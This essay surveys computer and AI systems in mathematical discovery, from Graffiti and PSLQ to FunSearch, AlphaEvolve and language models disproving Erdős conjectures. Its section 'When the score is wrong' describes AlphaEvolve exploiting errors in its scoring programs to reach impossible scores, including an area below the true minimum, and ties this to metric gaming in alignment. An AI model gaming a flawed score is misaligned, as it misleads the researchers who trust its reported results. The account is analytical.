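Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston wrote Graffiti in the mid-1980s to make conjectures about graphs. Graffiti stored a collection of graphs with their invariants, which are numbers that depend only on the graph and not on how you draw it, such as the number of vertices. It searched for inequalities that held for every graph in the collection, in forms such as I ≤ J and I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter is an invariant or the number 1.

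This produces far too many conjectures. With 20 invariants and the number 1, there are 231 possible sums of two terms and 53,130 ways to put one sum below another. Many of the inequalities that pass the check against stored graphs are trivially true. DeLaVina writes in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* that more than half of the early program consisted of heuristics for deleting such conjectures. One heuristic removed any inequality that followed from two others. Another removed conjectures about a special class of graphs if they also held for graphs in general. Fajtlowicz still held back many of the rest, explaining, "I do not want to communicate too many true but trivial conjectures".

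In the 1990s he and Ermelinda DeLaVina, then his student, developed a stricter filter called the Dalmatian heuristic. It keeps a new bound on an invariant only if the bound holds for every stored graph and is better than all the bounds kept so far for at least one of them.

The independence number of a graph is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Suppose a program stores just three graphs: a triangle, a path of four vertices, and a star with four outer vertices joined to a central one. It then proposes the lower bounds on the independence number in the table, from top to bottom. The distance between two vertices is the fewest edges on a path between them. Each vertex has a distance to the vertex farthest from it, and the diameter is the largest of these distances while the radius is the smallest. The maximum degree is the largest number of edges at any vertex,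 and a leaf is a vertex with only one edge.

| | Triangle | Path | Star | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 2 | 4 | |
| Radius | 1 | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| Half the diameter | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Discard, because it never beats the radius |
| Maximum degree | 2 | 2 | 4 | Discard, because it is too high for the triangle |
| Number of leaves | 0 | 2 | 4 | Keep, because it beats the radius for the star |

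For each stored graph, at least one of the two remaining bounds equals the independence number, so no further bound can pass and the program stops. The radius bound is a theorem. The leaf bound is false, because a single edge has two leaves and an independence number of 1. Once someone adds that graph to the collection, the program must discard the leaf bound, which again leaves it without a good bound for the star.

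The filter therefore removes repetition well, but it doesn't test whether a conjecture is true of graphs outside the collection, or whether it is deep. People judged both. Fajtlowicz usually added one counterexample at a time and ran Graffiti again. He sent promising conjectures to graph theorists and kept a public list called *Written on the Wall*. Other researchers tested about 200 of Graffiti's conjectures on every graph with up to ten vertices and refuted more than 40.

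Many of the remaining conjectures deserved attention. In 1988 Fan Chung proved an early one, that the average distance between vertices is never more than the independence number. Colton and colleagues counted over 60 papers on Graffiti's conjectures, and by 2004 DeLaVina put the number at about 80, some by leading mathematicians such as Paul Erdős and László Lovász. These counts don't measure how much insight the papers contained, but they show that experts found the conjectures worth studying. This is partly because many of the invariants take a long time to compute, so an easily calculated bound is useful even if nobody finds it beautiful.

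In *Automated Conjecturing I*, Larson and Van Cleemput rebuilt the filter for a later program and let the user also enter known theorems. A new conjecture must then improve on those theorems as well for at least one stored example, which removes any conjecture they already imply.

### PSLQ and a formula for π

Computers can also look for formulas by matching decimals. The PSLQ algorithm, which Helaman Ferguson and David Bailey published in the early 1990s, takes a list of numbers calculated to high precision and looks for integer weights, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the list equal zero. If it finds none, it can show that any such weights must exceed a certain size.

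Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe had a particular use in mind. They knew that a certain series for the logarithm of 2 lets you calculate a binary digit far along without finding the earlier ones, and they wanted a series like that for π. Let S_j be the sum of 1/(16^i (8i + j)) over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In 1995 a search with PSLQ turned up

π = 4S₁ − 2S₄ − S₅ − S₆

The terms with i = 0 give 4 − 1/2 − 1/5 − 1/6, or about 3.1333, and those with i = 1 bring the total to 3.1414.

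A match like this is much better evidence than a long table of cases such as the one for the Mertens conjecture. There are about 4 million ways to choose five whole numbers between −10 and 10, so a few of them will make a weighted sum of five given numbers come very close to zero by chance. But luck would account for only the first handful of digits, not 50 or 100. In any case, the formula soon had a proof. Writing each sum as an integral turns the right-hand side into

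∫ (16y − 16)/(y⁴ − 2y³ + 4y − 4) dy, for y from 0 to 1,

and ordinary calculus shows that this equals π.

Multiplying the formula by 16^d and discarding the whole-number part gives the base-16 digits of π after position d. A typical term becomes 16^(d−i)/(8i + j), and only the remainder of 16^(d−i) on division by 8i + j affects the fractional part. Computers can find that remainder quickly by repeated squaring, even when d is very large. Colton and colleagues call the formula "remarkably simple". It has a short explanation, and mathematicians later found similar formulas for other constants, so it counts as insight by the tests of explanation and reuse.

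### The Ramanujan Machine

Gal Raayoni, Ido Kaminer and colleagues at the Technion in Israel designed the Ramanujan Machine to search without such a specific aim. They described it in Nature in 2021. One of its algorithms calculates a large table of simple expressions in a constant such as π or e, and another large table of continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions without end. It looks for values that agree to several digits, then recalculates the matches to many more digits to remove coincidences. One result was

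e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

The Ramanujan Machine found dozens of known formulas as well as others its designers believed to be new, including some for Catalan's constant and values of the zeta function. It gave no proofs, so the team invited the public to supply them. Several formulas were simple to prove, while others were still unproved when the Nature paper appeared.

The number theorist Frank Calegari had objected soon after the project's first announcement in 2019 that its formulas were already known or easy to derive from classical results. A close relative of the formula above shows how easy it can be. If the numbers start at 3 instead of 4, the fraction equals e:

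e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

Cutting the formula off early gives 3, 11/4, 49/18 and so on. 11/4 is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4, and 49/18 is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/18. Each value is the usual series for e up to some term 1/m!, plus a correction of 1/(m × m!). A short induction proves that this pattern continues, and the correction shrinks to zero as m grows. So the formula is the textbook series in another form, and anyone who knows the series learns little from it. Methods that go back to Euler and Gauss also cover the formula for e/(e − 2).

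Calegari's objection is strong for formulas like these and weaker for the ones that resisted proof. Later work from the same group also made the collection more valuable. In a 2025 paper, *From Euler to AI*, Tomer Raz, Kaminer and colleagues gathered several hundred formulas for π from the research literature and proved relations among more than 90% of them. Over 40% came from a single mathematical object, which explains why so many formulas exist.

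Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, lists the Ramanujan Machine among the field's notable successes. He also describes the Birch Test, which requires a machine-guided discovery to be automatic, meaningful to human experts and significant to the field. He thinks three results have arguably come close to passing, but the Ramanujan Machine's formulas are not among them.

### Generating and selecting

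All these programs could easily produce statements. The Ramanujan Machine's numerical check was probably the most reliable at removing false ones, but it didn't remove formulas that followed easily from old theory. Graffiti's filter let some false conjectures through, but most of them were at least about quantities that graph theorists wanted to bound, because Fajtlowicz had chosen the invariants. PSLQ had no measure of interest and didn't need one, because Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe had decided in advance what kind of formula would be useful.

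Researchers are now trying to automate the choice of which concepts are interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fermat, an environment in which programs define concepts, make conjectures and try to prove them. Lenat wrote AM's scoring rules by hand, whereas in Fermat a language model writes small programs that score how interesting a concept is, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps and varies those that lead to better discoveries. This worked notably better than fixed scoring rules at rediscovering elementary number theory. But people already value that mathematics, so the result is weak evidence that such scores would pick out a good concept nobody has seen before.

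Lenat faced the same difficulty in 1976. AM had to rate a concept as soon as it appeared, but a concept's worth often becomes clear only after people have used it. He described heuristics as "compiled hindsight". *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* explains mathematicians' taste in a similar way. Mathematicians whose results help others shorten later proofs attract students and imitators, so over generations the field accumulates habits that tend to lead to reusable questions, even if nobody can say why those habits work. If that is right, a score trained on past successes may do well near familiar mathematics and worse further away, where AM's rules stopped working.

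## Machine learning as a guide: knots, murmurations and evolved programs

AM had to rate its own concepts, and many of its ratings were poor. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues from DeepMind, Oxford and Sydney left that judgement to mathematicians. The team used machine learning only to find out whether two kinds of measurement were related and which of the measurements mattered. Experts then wrote the conjecture.

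### Predicting one quantity from others

The method starts with a guess that two sets of measurements of the same objects are related. A program computes both sets for a large number of examples. The researchers then train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to predict one set from the other, and test it on examples held out from training. If it does better than chance, there is probably a relationship to look for. Failure is much weaker evidence, because a relationship may exist but be too complicated for that network to learn.

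The next step is to measure how much the network's error changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose a network has learned to predict the number of faces of a convex polyhedron from its number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area. By Euler's formula, the number of faces is edges − vertices + 2, or 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 for a cube. The network should therefore be sensitive to the numbers of vertices and edges but hardly at all to the volume and surface area. A mathematician who saw this would know which two numbers to put in a formula, but would still have to find the formula.

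### A theorem about knots

A knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you deform the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra and gives information about surfaces in four dimensions. Other invariants come from geometry. Most knots are hyperbolic, which means the space around them has a natural geometry of constant negative curvature, and therefore a definite volume. Mathematicians knew of almost no connections between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

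Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from a list of its geometric invariants. The network was right for 78% of the held-out knots, compared with 25% for chance, and was never wrong by more than 2. Three inputs mattered most to its predictions. All three describe the cusp, a tube around the knot whose surface unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side of the parallelogram, λ, runs along the knot and is a positive real number. The other, μ, runs around the knot and is a complex number, whose real and imaginary parts are two of the three inputs. A second network given only these three inputs did as well.

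The relationship was not a straight line in any of the three. The mathematicians found that it became one if they combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. A straight-line fit using the slope alone also reached 78%, so the slope captured everything about the signature that the network had learned. For example, the knot 12a52 has λ = 27.72 and μ = −1.284 + 0.515i, which gives a slope of −18.6. Twice its signature is −16.

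They first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. Several large datasets supported this, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings. The team then disproved the conjecture by building counterexamples from braids.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why the conjecture fails. Adding q full twists to three parallel strands of a knot that all run in the same direction changes the slope by about −9q for large q, but changes twice the signature by only about −8q. The gap between them therefore grows with q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of constants makes the conjecture true.

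Twisting does make another quantity very small. The injectivity radius is roughly half the length of the shortest loop, away from the cusp, that cannot shrink to a point. It was also among the inputs to which the network was most sensitive. The team proved that, for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The computed examples show that c must be at least 0.234 and suggest that 0.3 may be enough. The injectivity radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume, which helps explain why so many ordinary knots had agreed with the false conjecture.

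The proof also explains the connection. It cuts the space around the knot into tetrahedra, and the right-hand side of the inequality limits how many are needed. It then uses these pieces to build a surface that has the knot as its edge and winds around it in a way that matches the slope. An older theorem of Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland gives a way to calculate the signature from any such surface. The theorem implies that when the surface is simple, the slope and twice the signature can differ only slightly.

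The theorem also helps with Dehn surgery, in which you remove a tube around a knot and glue it back differently. The result is usually hyperbolic, and the theorem limits where the exceptions can be. For one well-studied knot, the exceptions other than the trivial gluing correspond to 16, 17, 18, 18.5, 19 and 20. With their signs reversed, the slope is 18.2 and twice the signature is 16. The discovery therefore counts as insight by the tests of explanation and reuse, but the network supplied neither the slope nor the proof.

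The DeepMind team also applied the method to permutations, the ways of ordering a list. Between two permutations there can be a network of others, called a Bruhat interval. Mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that its unlabelled shape determines an important polynomial. The neural network was unusually sensitive to certain edges, which led the team to split each interval into a hypercube and an interval for lists with one item fewer. They proved a formula for the polynomial using one such split. They also conjectured that any split of this kind would work, and checked this for about three million intervals. A proof would settle the older conjecture.

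### Murmurations

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver were training programs to predict the rank of an elliptic curve from the numbers a_p, the amounts by which its point counts modulo each prime p fall short of p + 1. The Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture gives a reason to expect this to work. In 2022, working with Alexey Pozdnyakov, they looked for what the programs might be using and found a pattern that the conjecture had not led anyone to expect.

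To see the pattern, you collect all the elliptic curves whose conductors lie in some range, such as 7,500 to 10,000, and sort them by rank. For each prime p, you average a_p over the curves of each rank, then plot the averages against p. The pattern isn't visible in a single curve, because near p = 1,000 its a_p can be anywhere between about −63 and 63. But the averages for rank 0 and rank 1 form waves that rise and fall in opposite directions. The discoverers named them murmurations, after the shapes that flocks of starlings make.

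At small primes the average a_p is lower for rank 1 than for rank 0, as expected, since curves of higher rank tend to have more points. But at larger primes the order reverses, then reverses again. This pattern appears only when you combine many curves at one prime, and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had combined many primes for one curve. The curves also need similar conductors, because the waves depend on the size of p relative to the conductor and would otherwise blur together.

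*Variations on murmurations* (Martin, 2025) credits Andrew Sutherland's much larger computations with making the pattern clear and suggesting that other families have it too. These computations can use a curve's root number in place of its rank. The root number is 1 or −1 and, according to the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, shows whether the rank is even or odd. Multiplying each a_p by the root number before averaging combines the two waves into one.

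Nina Zubrilina proved in *Murmurations* (2023) that the waves exist for a large family of modular forms. Every elliptic curve has a matching modular form with the same a_p, but most modular forms don't come from elliptic curves. An exact formula expresses the sum of the weighted coefficients of all the forms at one level, which corresponds to the conductor, in terms of well-understood class numbers. Averaging over many levels then gives a smooth wave. The proof doesn't carry over to elliptic curves, because the formula covers all the forms together and can't be restricted to the few that match curves.

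The references in *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation* (2026) include later papers on murmurations in several other families, such as Dirichlet characters and Maass forms. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) studies elliptic curves sorted by the size of their coefficients instead of by conductor. Yang-Hui He still described the murmuration conjectures as open in November 2025. The discovery has therefore done well on prediction and reuse, but a full explanation exists only for related families.

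He also names murmurations and the DeepMind knot work as two of the three results that have come close to passing the Birch Test, though he is hardly a neutral judge of murmurations. Both clearly fail the test's requirement that a discovery be automatic, because people chose the data and decided what to plot.

### FunSearch and a record in eight dimensions

A trained network is hard to read, so mathematicians have to probe it to find out what it has learned. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, developed at Google DeepMind, produces a short computer program that people can read. The user supplies a simple starting program and an automatic score, a number that a computer calculates to rate each result without human judgement. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

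1. It picks two programs from its collection, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. A language model reads both, worst first, and writes a new version.
3. FunSearch runs the new program and discards it if it fails or breaks the rules.
4. Otherwise it scores the program and adds it to the collection.

FunSearch divides its collection of programs into several separate groups so that one early success can't take over the whole search. Every four hours it empties the worst half of the groups and restarts each with a good program from one of the remaining groups. The published results took about a million calls to the language model.

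The best-known result is FunSearch's cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. Three entries add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all the same or all different. The points that use only 0 and 1 therefore form a cap set, because any three of them must differ in some coordinate, and two symbols can't give three different entries there. In eight dimensions this gives 2⁸ = 256 points. Combining the largest cap sets in dimensions 6 and 2, which have 112 and 4 points, gives 448. Before FunSearch, mathematicians had reached 496 with more elaborate combinations.

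FunSearch evolved only the function that gives each point a priority. The researchers supplied the loop that repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't break the rule. Even with this help, only four of 140 runs found the set of 512 points.

The researchers learned something about the set by reading the priority function, which checks whether entries at equal distances from the two ends of a point match. They simplified the function by hand into an explicit construction, which shares features with the 112-point set in dimension 6.

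A second program was more useful. Mathematicians also want to know the growth rate C for which the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ points. FunSearch found a building block for large cap sets that raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the program treated the building block's 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and they confirmed that the building block stays the same if you rotate the entries within any group. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities, and raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap between the two bounds remains.

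### AlphaEvolve and the 67 problems

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit programs of several hundred lines and needs thousands of calls to a language model instead of millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and reported both their successes and failures. In most of the problems, the goal is to find an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible.

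The team used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, each program is a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. In generaliser mode, each program must build an object of any size the user requests, and its score is an average over many sizes. The team usually chose search mode when trying to set records. The programs it produced were hard to interpret, but people could study the objects those programs found.

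AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. It fell short on the other eight. The table gives four examples.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most balls that can touch one ball in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 |
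| Lower limit on a constant comparing sums with differences | 1.1447 | 1.1584 |
| Longest sequence of 1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

People soon raised the third figure to 1.1731, using methods closer to the older ones. In the last problem, the goal is to find the longest sequence in which the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never add up to more than 2 or less than −2, whatever d is and wherever you stop adding. AlphaEvolve reached only 200 terms before the team suggested sequences in which the term at position mn is the product of the terms at positions m and n. Mathematicians already knew that the longest possible sequence has exactly 1,160 terms.

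A hint also helped on another problem, where AlphaEvolve did badly until the team told it that a much better construction existed. It then found one, though the team had not described it. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did better when an expert on the problem used it. They conclude that it is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. They add that the 67 problems are of a kind that suits optimisation, so the tally is weak evidence of how the method would do on mathematics in general.

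People learn very little from some of the records. For one inequality about a function combined with itself, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 0.9016 to 0.961 using a step function with 50,000 steps, which is so irregular that it is hard to plot. Anyone can verify the bound, but so far nobody has found an idea in it.

In other cases the output led people to new theorems. One problem is to find a small Nikodym set in a space whose coordinates are remainders modulo a prime. For every point in the space, such a set contains all of some line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. AlphaEvolve proposed a set in three dimensions built from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The team replaced them with simpler surfaces and some random choices, and obtained smaller sets than anyone had before. Terence Tao, one of the four authors, wrote a separate paper on the result.

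For the related Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the team automated more of the work. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, Google's Deep Think worked out its size and produced a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand.

### When the score is wrong

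AlphaEvolve keeps whatever scores well, even if the score is flawed. The first problem the team tried involves integrals, which their scoring program estimated numerically. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always ended up with very irregular ones that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the estimates. The team would now allow only step functions of a fixed width, whose integrals a program can calculate exactly.

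A similar flaw appears when a program checks a condition only at selected points. If a function must never be negative and the program checks only whole numbers, it will accept −sin²(πx), which is negative everywhere else.

The team also made a mistake in geometry. They wanted to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large graph with a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, each giving one point on a plot of triangles against edges. The team scored them by the area under straight lines joining these points, with smaller areas scoring better. But the true boundary is made of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on an arc passes below it, where no graph can exist. AlphaEvolve's search settled on points that exploited this, and it reported an area smaller than the true minimum.

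The team noticed because Alexander Razborov had already proved what the boundary is. They replaced the straight lines with others that can never pass below the boundary, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the right answer. If the problem had been open, nobody would have known the true area, and a slightly inflated score could have looked like a new record.

A correctly calculated score can also mislead. In one problem, the goal is to find a set of N numbers with as few different sums and products as possible, where arithmetic is modulo a prime p and N is close to √p. Mathematicians know how to get down to about N^(3/2), and they care about what happens as p grows. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The team traced the improvement to features of small sets that stop mattering as p grows. Similarly, growth like log log x is too slow to see in a table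 of the Mertens function.

All these cases have a specification gap, a difference between what the score measures and what people wanted to know. This gap is more dangerous in alignment research, where agents may game a metric and researchers have no theorem for determining which scores are impossible.

Sometimes, though, a surprising score means that the people were wrong. The team studied polynomials whose roots add up to zero. They compared the fourth powers of the sizes of the roots with the same quantity for the critical points, where the derivative is zero. For degree 5 they expected the ratio of the critical points' total to the roots' total to get as high as 0.6, but the limit AlphaEvolve indicated was about 0.543. The roots 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3 reach that limit. The critical points are then 2, 2, −3 and −1, and the ratio is

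(16 + 16 + 81 + 1) / (3 × 16 + 2 × 81) = 114/210 = 0.543

The team had overlooked that reaching 0.6 would take five real roots of the same absolute value, which can't add up to zero. They conjectured the corrected limit for every odd degree from 5 up, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved it.

### From output to idea

| Case | What the system supplied | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Knots | Three inputs that mattered | The slope, the counterexamples and the proof |
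| Murmurations | Good predictions of rank | The averages to plot, and a proof for related families |
| Cap sets | A short program | A symmetry that narrowed the next search |
| Nikodym sets | A program with complicated surfaces | Simpler surfaces and a better result |
| The 50,000-step function | A better limit | No explanation yet |

The most complete outputs did not lead to the most insight. The knot theorists had only a list of three important inputs, so they had to work out how the inputs were related before they had a result. The step function was itself a record, and nobody needed to understand it to report the new limit. Readable programs fall in between. People can use them as they are, but the cap-set researchers gained most from asking why the program grouped its coordinates.

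Reading the program also led to a discovery in a later project on Bruhat intervals. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians were looking for intervals with a large d-invariant, and Adam Wagner of DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight. It returned about 50 lines of code. While trying to understand them, Ellenberg noticed that the program shrinks to about five lines if the number of items in the list is a power of 2. The mathematicians discovered from the shorter version that these intervals contain enormous hypercubes. Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that they had asked for something else and had not expected hypercubes.

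Williamson had also worked on the 2021 study, in which hypercubes turned up in the same intervals. He says experiments of this kind used to take serious engineering effort. One that would have taken him two weeks two years earlier now takes 20 minutes, he says, though most still don't work.

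## Short arguments found by language models: unit distances, primitive sets and the Jacobian conjecture

AlphaEvolve can work only on problems that come with an automatic score, but people can give a general-purpose language model a conjecture and ask for a proof or a counterexample. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand of them. GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in print. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Live in the Future, 2026), and Weil deleted it.

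Bloom had started the list for his own use in early 2023, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). He hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting ones. When he marked a problem as open, he meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The ten answers therefore helped him, but they weren't new discoveries, because other people had already found them. François Charton, an AI engineer, told Physics World that language models have proved useful for literature search.

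By the following spring, models were solving previously unsolved Erdős problems. Castelvecchi reported in Nature that they still mostly reworked techniques from the existing literature (*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, 2026). But an old technique can give new insight if nobody knew it applied to the problem.

### Unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and counting neighbours point by point counts each pair twice.

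Erdős noticed that a grid can have more pairs of points at a longer distance than at the distance between neighbors. In a large grid with spacing 1, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If you shrink a large grid of n points until √65 becomes 1, it has about 8n pairs at distance 1.

The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13. If i is the square root of −1, then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √65 from the origin, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 adds another choice and doubles the number of neighbours. It also increases the distance, which has to fit inside the grid. With the best choice of distance, the grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at that distance,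 where c is a constant.

As n grows, c/log log n shrinks to zero, so the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics and had been testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, along with comments by each of the nine mathematicians.

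The proof replaces the numbers a + bi with numbers from larger number fields, which people build by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. In the fields used here, each number has f complex coordinates, so you can picture it as a point in f planes at once. The argument has four steps:

1. Fix a prime, such as 101. Among the numbers a + bi it splits into one pair of factors, but in these fields it splits into f pairs. One prime therefore gives f independent choices.
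2. Take k factors from each pair, in any mixture of the two. This gives k + 1 options for each pair and (k + 1)^f combinations in all.
3. These factors are generally not numbers but ideals, which are sets of numbers that behave like factors. Sort the combinations into types and compare those in the commonest type. This gives at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f actual numbers, where r measures the complexity of the field. Each has absolute value 1 in all f planes, as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 does in the ordinary plane.
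4. Collect the numbers in the field, with a suitable common denominator, that lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre in every plane. Then keep only one plane. Adding a number from step 3 moves a point by exactly 1.

There are at most C^f points, and each has on average at least c^f neighbours at distance 1, where C and c don't depend on f. If c is greater than 1, the average number of neighbours grows like a fixed power of the number of points, which contradicts the conjecture. A large enough k makes c greater than 1, provided r stays bounded as f grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of such fields, and later number theorists had found ways to make chosen primes split in all of them.

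Alon and colleagues take k to be about 7.6 × 10^17, which makes C enormous and the gain in the exponent tiny. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and got a far better exponent. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online table of results, lists further improvements posted within a week, some by people working with ChatGPT.

| Bound | Exponent of n |
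|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | Falls towards 1 |
| Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6 × 10^−38 |
| Sawin | 1.014 |
| Best forum post by late May | 1.036 |
| Most that this method can give, according to Sawin | 1.243 |
| Upper limit for any arrangement, proved in 1984 | 1.333 |

### Why people missed it, and what they have done with it

Sawin explains in the companion paper why the construction was hard to find. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and let the distance grow. The leading term is then the same as for the grid, whichever field you choose, so there is no sign that a larger field would help. The gain appears only if you keep the primes fixed and let the field grow. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often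 fails.

Bloom points out that a mathematician would also have had to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, and know enough about number fields to complete the disproof. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that experts like those who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to bring such a group together.

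The proof can be explained briefly, at least to readers who have taken a graduate course in number theory. The mathematicians also simplified it. The model had used many primes and a more awkward sequence of fields, and Sawin saw that one prime was enough. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* describes an intermediate version, found with Anthropic's Mythos model, that needs less number theory and gives an exponent of 1 + c/log log log n.

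Other mathematicians reused the idea within about a week. The sum-product conjecture of Erdős and Endre Szemerédi says that a large set of n numbers can't have both few sums and few products. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, have 19 different sums of two members but 42 different products. The powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have 19 products but 55 sums. According to the conjecture, at least one of the two counts must be close to n², up to factors smaller than any fixed power of n.

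Bloom, Sawin, Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov disproved the sum-product conjecture over the reals in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), again using fields whose degree grows with the size of the set. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), this was mostly human work, and the ideas already existed but the right combination was hard to find. *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026) followed in June. In July, *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) presented an AI agent's disproofs, which the paper's human author had checked.

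If growth in the degree is essential, the same construction should fail inside a single field, and *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) proved in October that it does. The conjecture may therefore still be true for whole numbers. Sawin also explained why the method faces serious obstacles with two related questions: how few different distances n points can have, and how many unit distances are possible in three dimensions.

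The unit-distance result therefore gave insight by all three tests, though more about number fields than about geometry. Bloom's answer to whether it taught people something new is "a moderated yes". He had hoped a proof of the conjecture would bring new geometric tools, but the counterexample brought none. Several experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* agree that a proof would have been much richer.

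### Primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are a primitive set, and so are the numbers from 11 to 20. To measure the size of such a set, Erdős added up 1/(a log a) over its members a. In 1935 he proved that this sum never exceeds a fixed limit. He later conjectured with András Sárközy and Szemerédi that the sum is at most slightly more than 1 if every member is large, which is problem 1196 on Bloom's list. Jared Lichtman had proved the best previous limit, about 1.399.

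Liam Price obtained a proof in April 2026 by giving the problem directly to GPT-5.4 Pro. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao, developed the proof's strategy into a general method.

The strategy uses a random process that starts with a number n and divides it by a randomly chosen prime power that is a divisor of n. Each such power of a prime p has probability log p/log n. For 12, the divisor 3 has probability log 3/log 12 (44%), and 2 and 4 each have probability log 2/log 12 (28%). These probabilities add up to 1 because log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. Repeating the step eventually reduces the number to 1.

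Reversing this process, with suitable probabilities, gives a random chain that starts at 1 and increases forever. Every number in the chain divides all the later ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The chances that the chain lands on each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. The chance of landing on a large number a is very close to 1/(a log a). If every member is large, these chances are nearly the same as the terms in Erdős's sum, so the sum is at most slightly more than 1.

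The proof also explains why earlier work fell short. In hindsight, Erdős and his successors had been using a chain with no randomness, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. That chain gives a limit of about 1.78 and can't do better, because the same argument covers a wider class of sets, some of which reach 1.78.

Specialists have already built a good deal on the new method. Alexeev and colleagues use it to:

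- prove another conjecture from 1966, about infinite chains in which each number divides the next
- give a short proof that no primitive set has a larger sum than the primes, which Lichtman had first proved by a longer route
- settle a corrected version of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had seen as unifying much of the subject.

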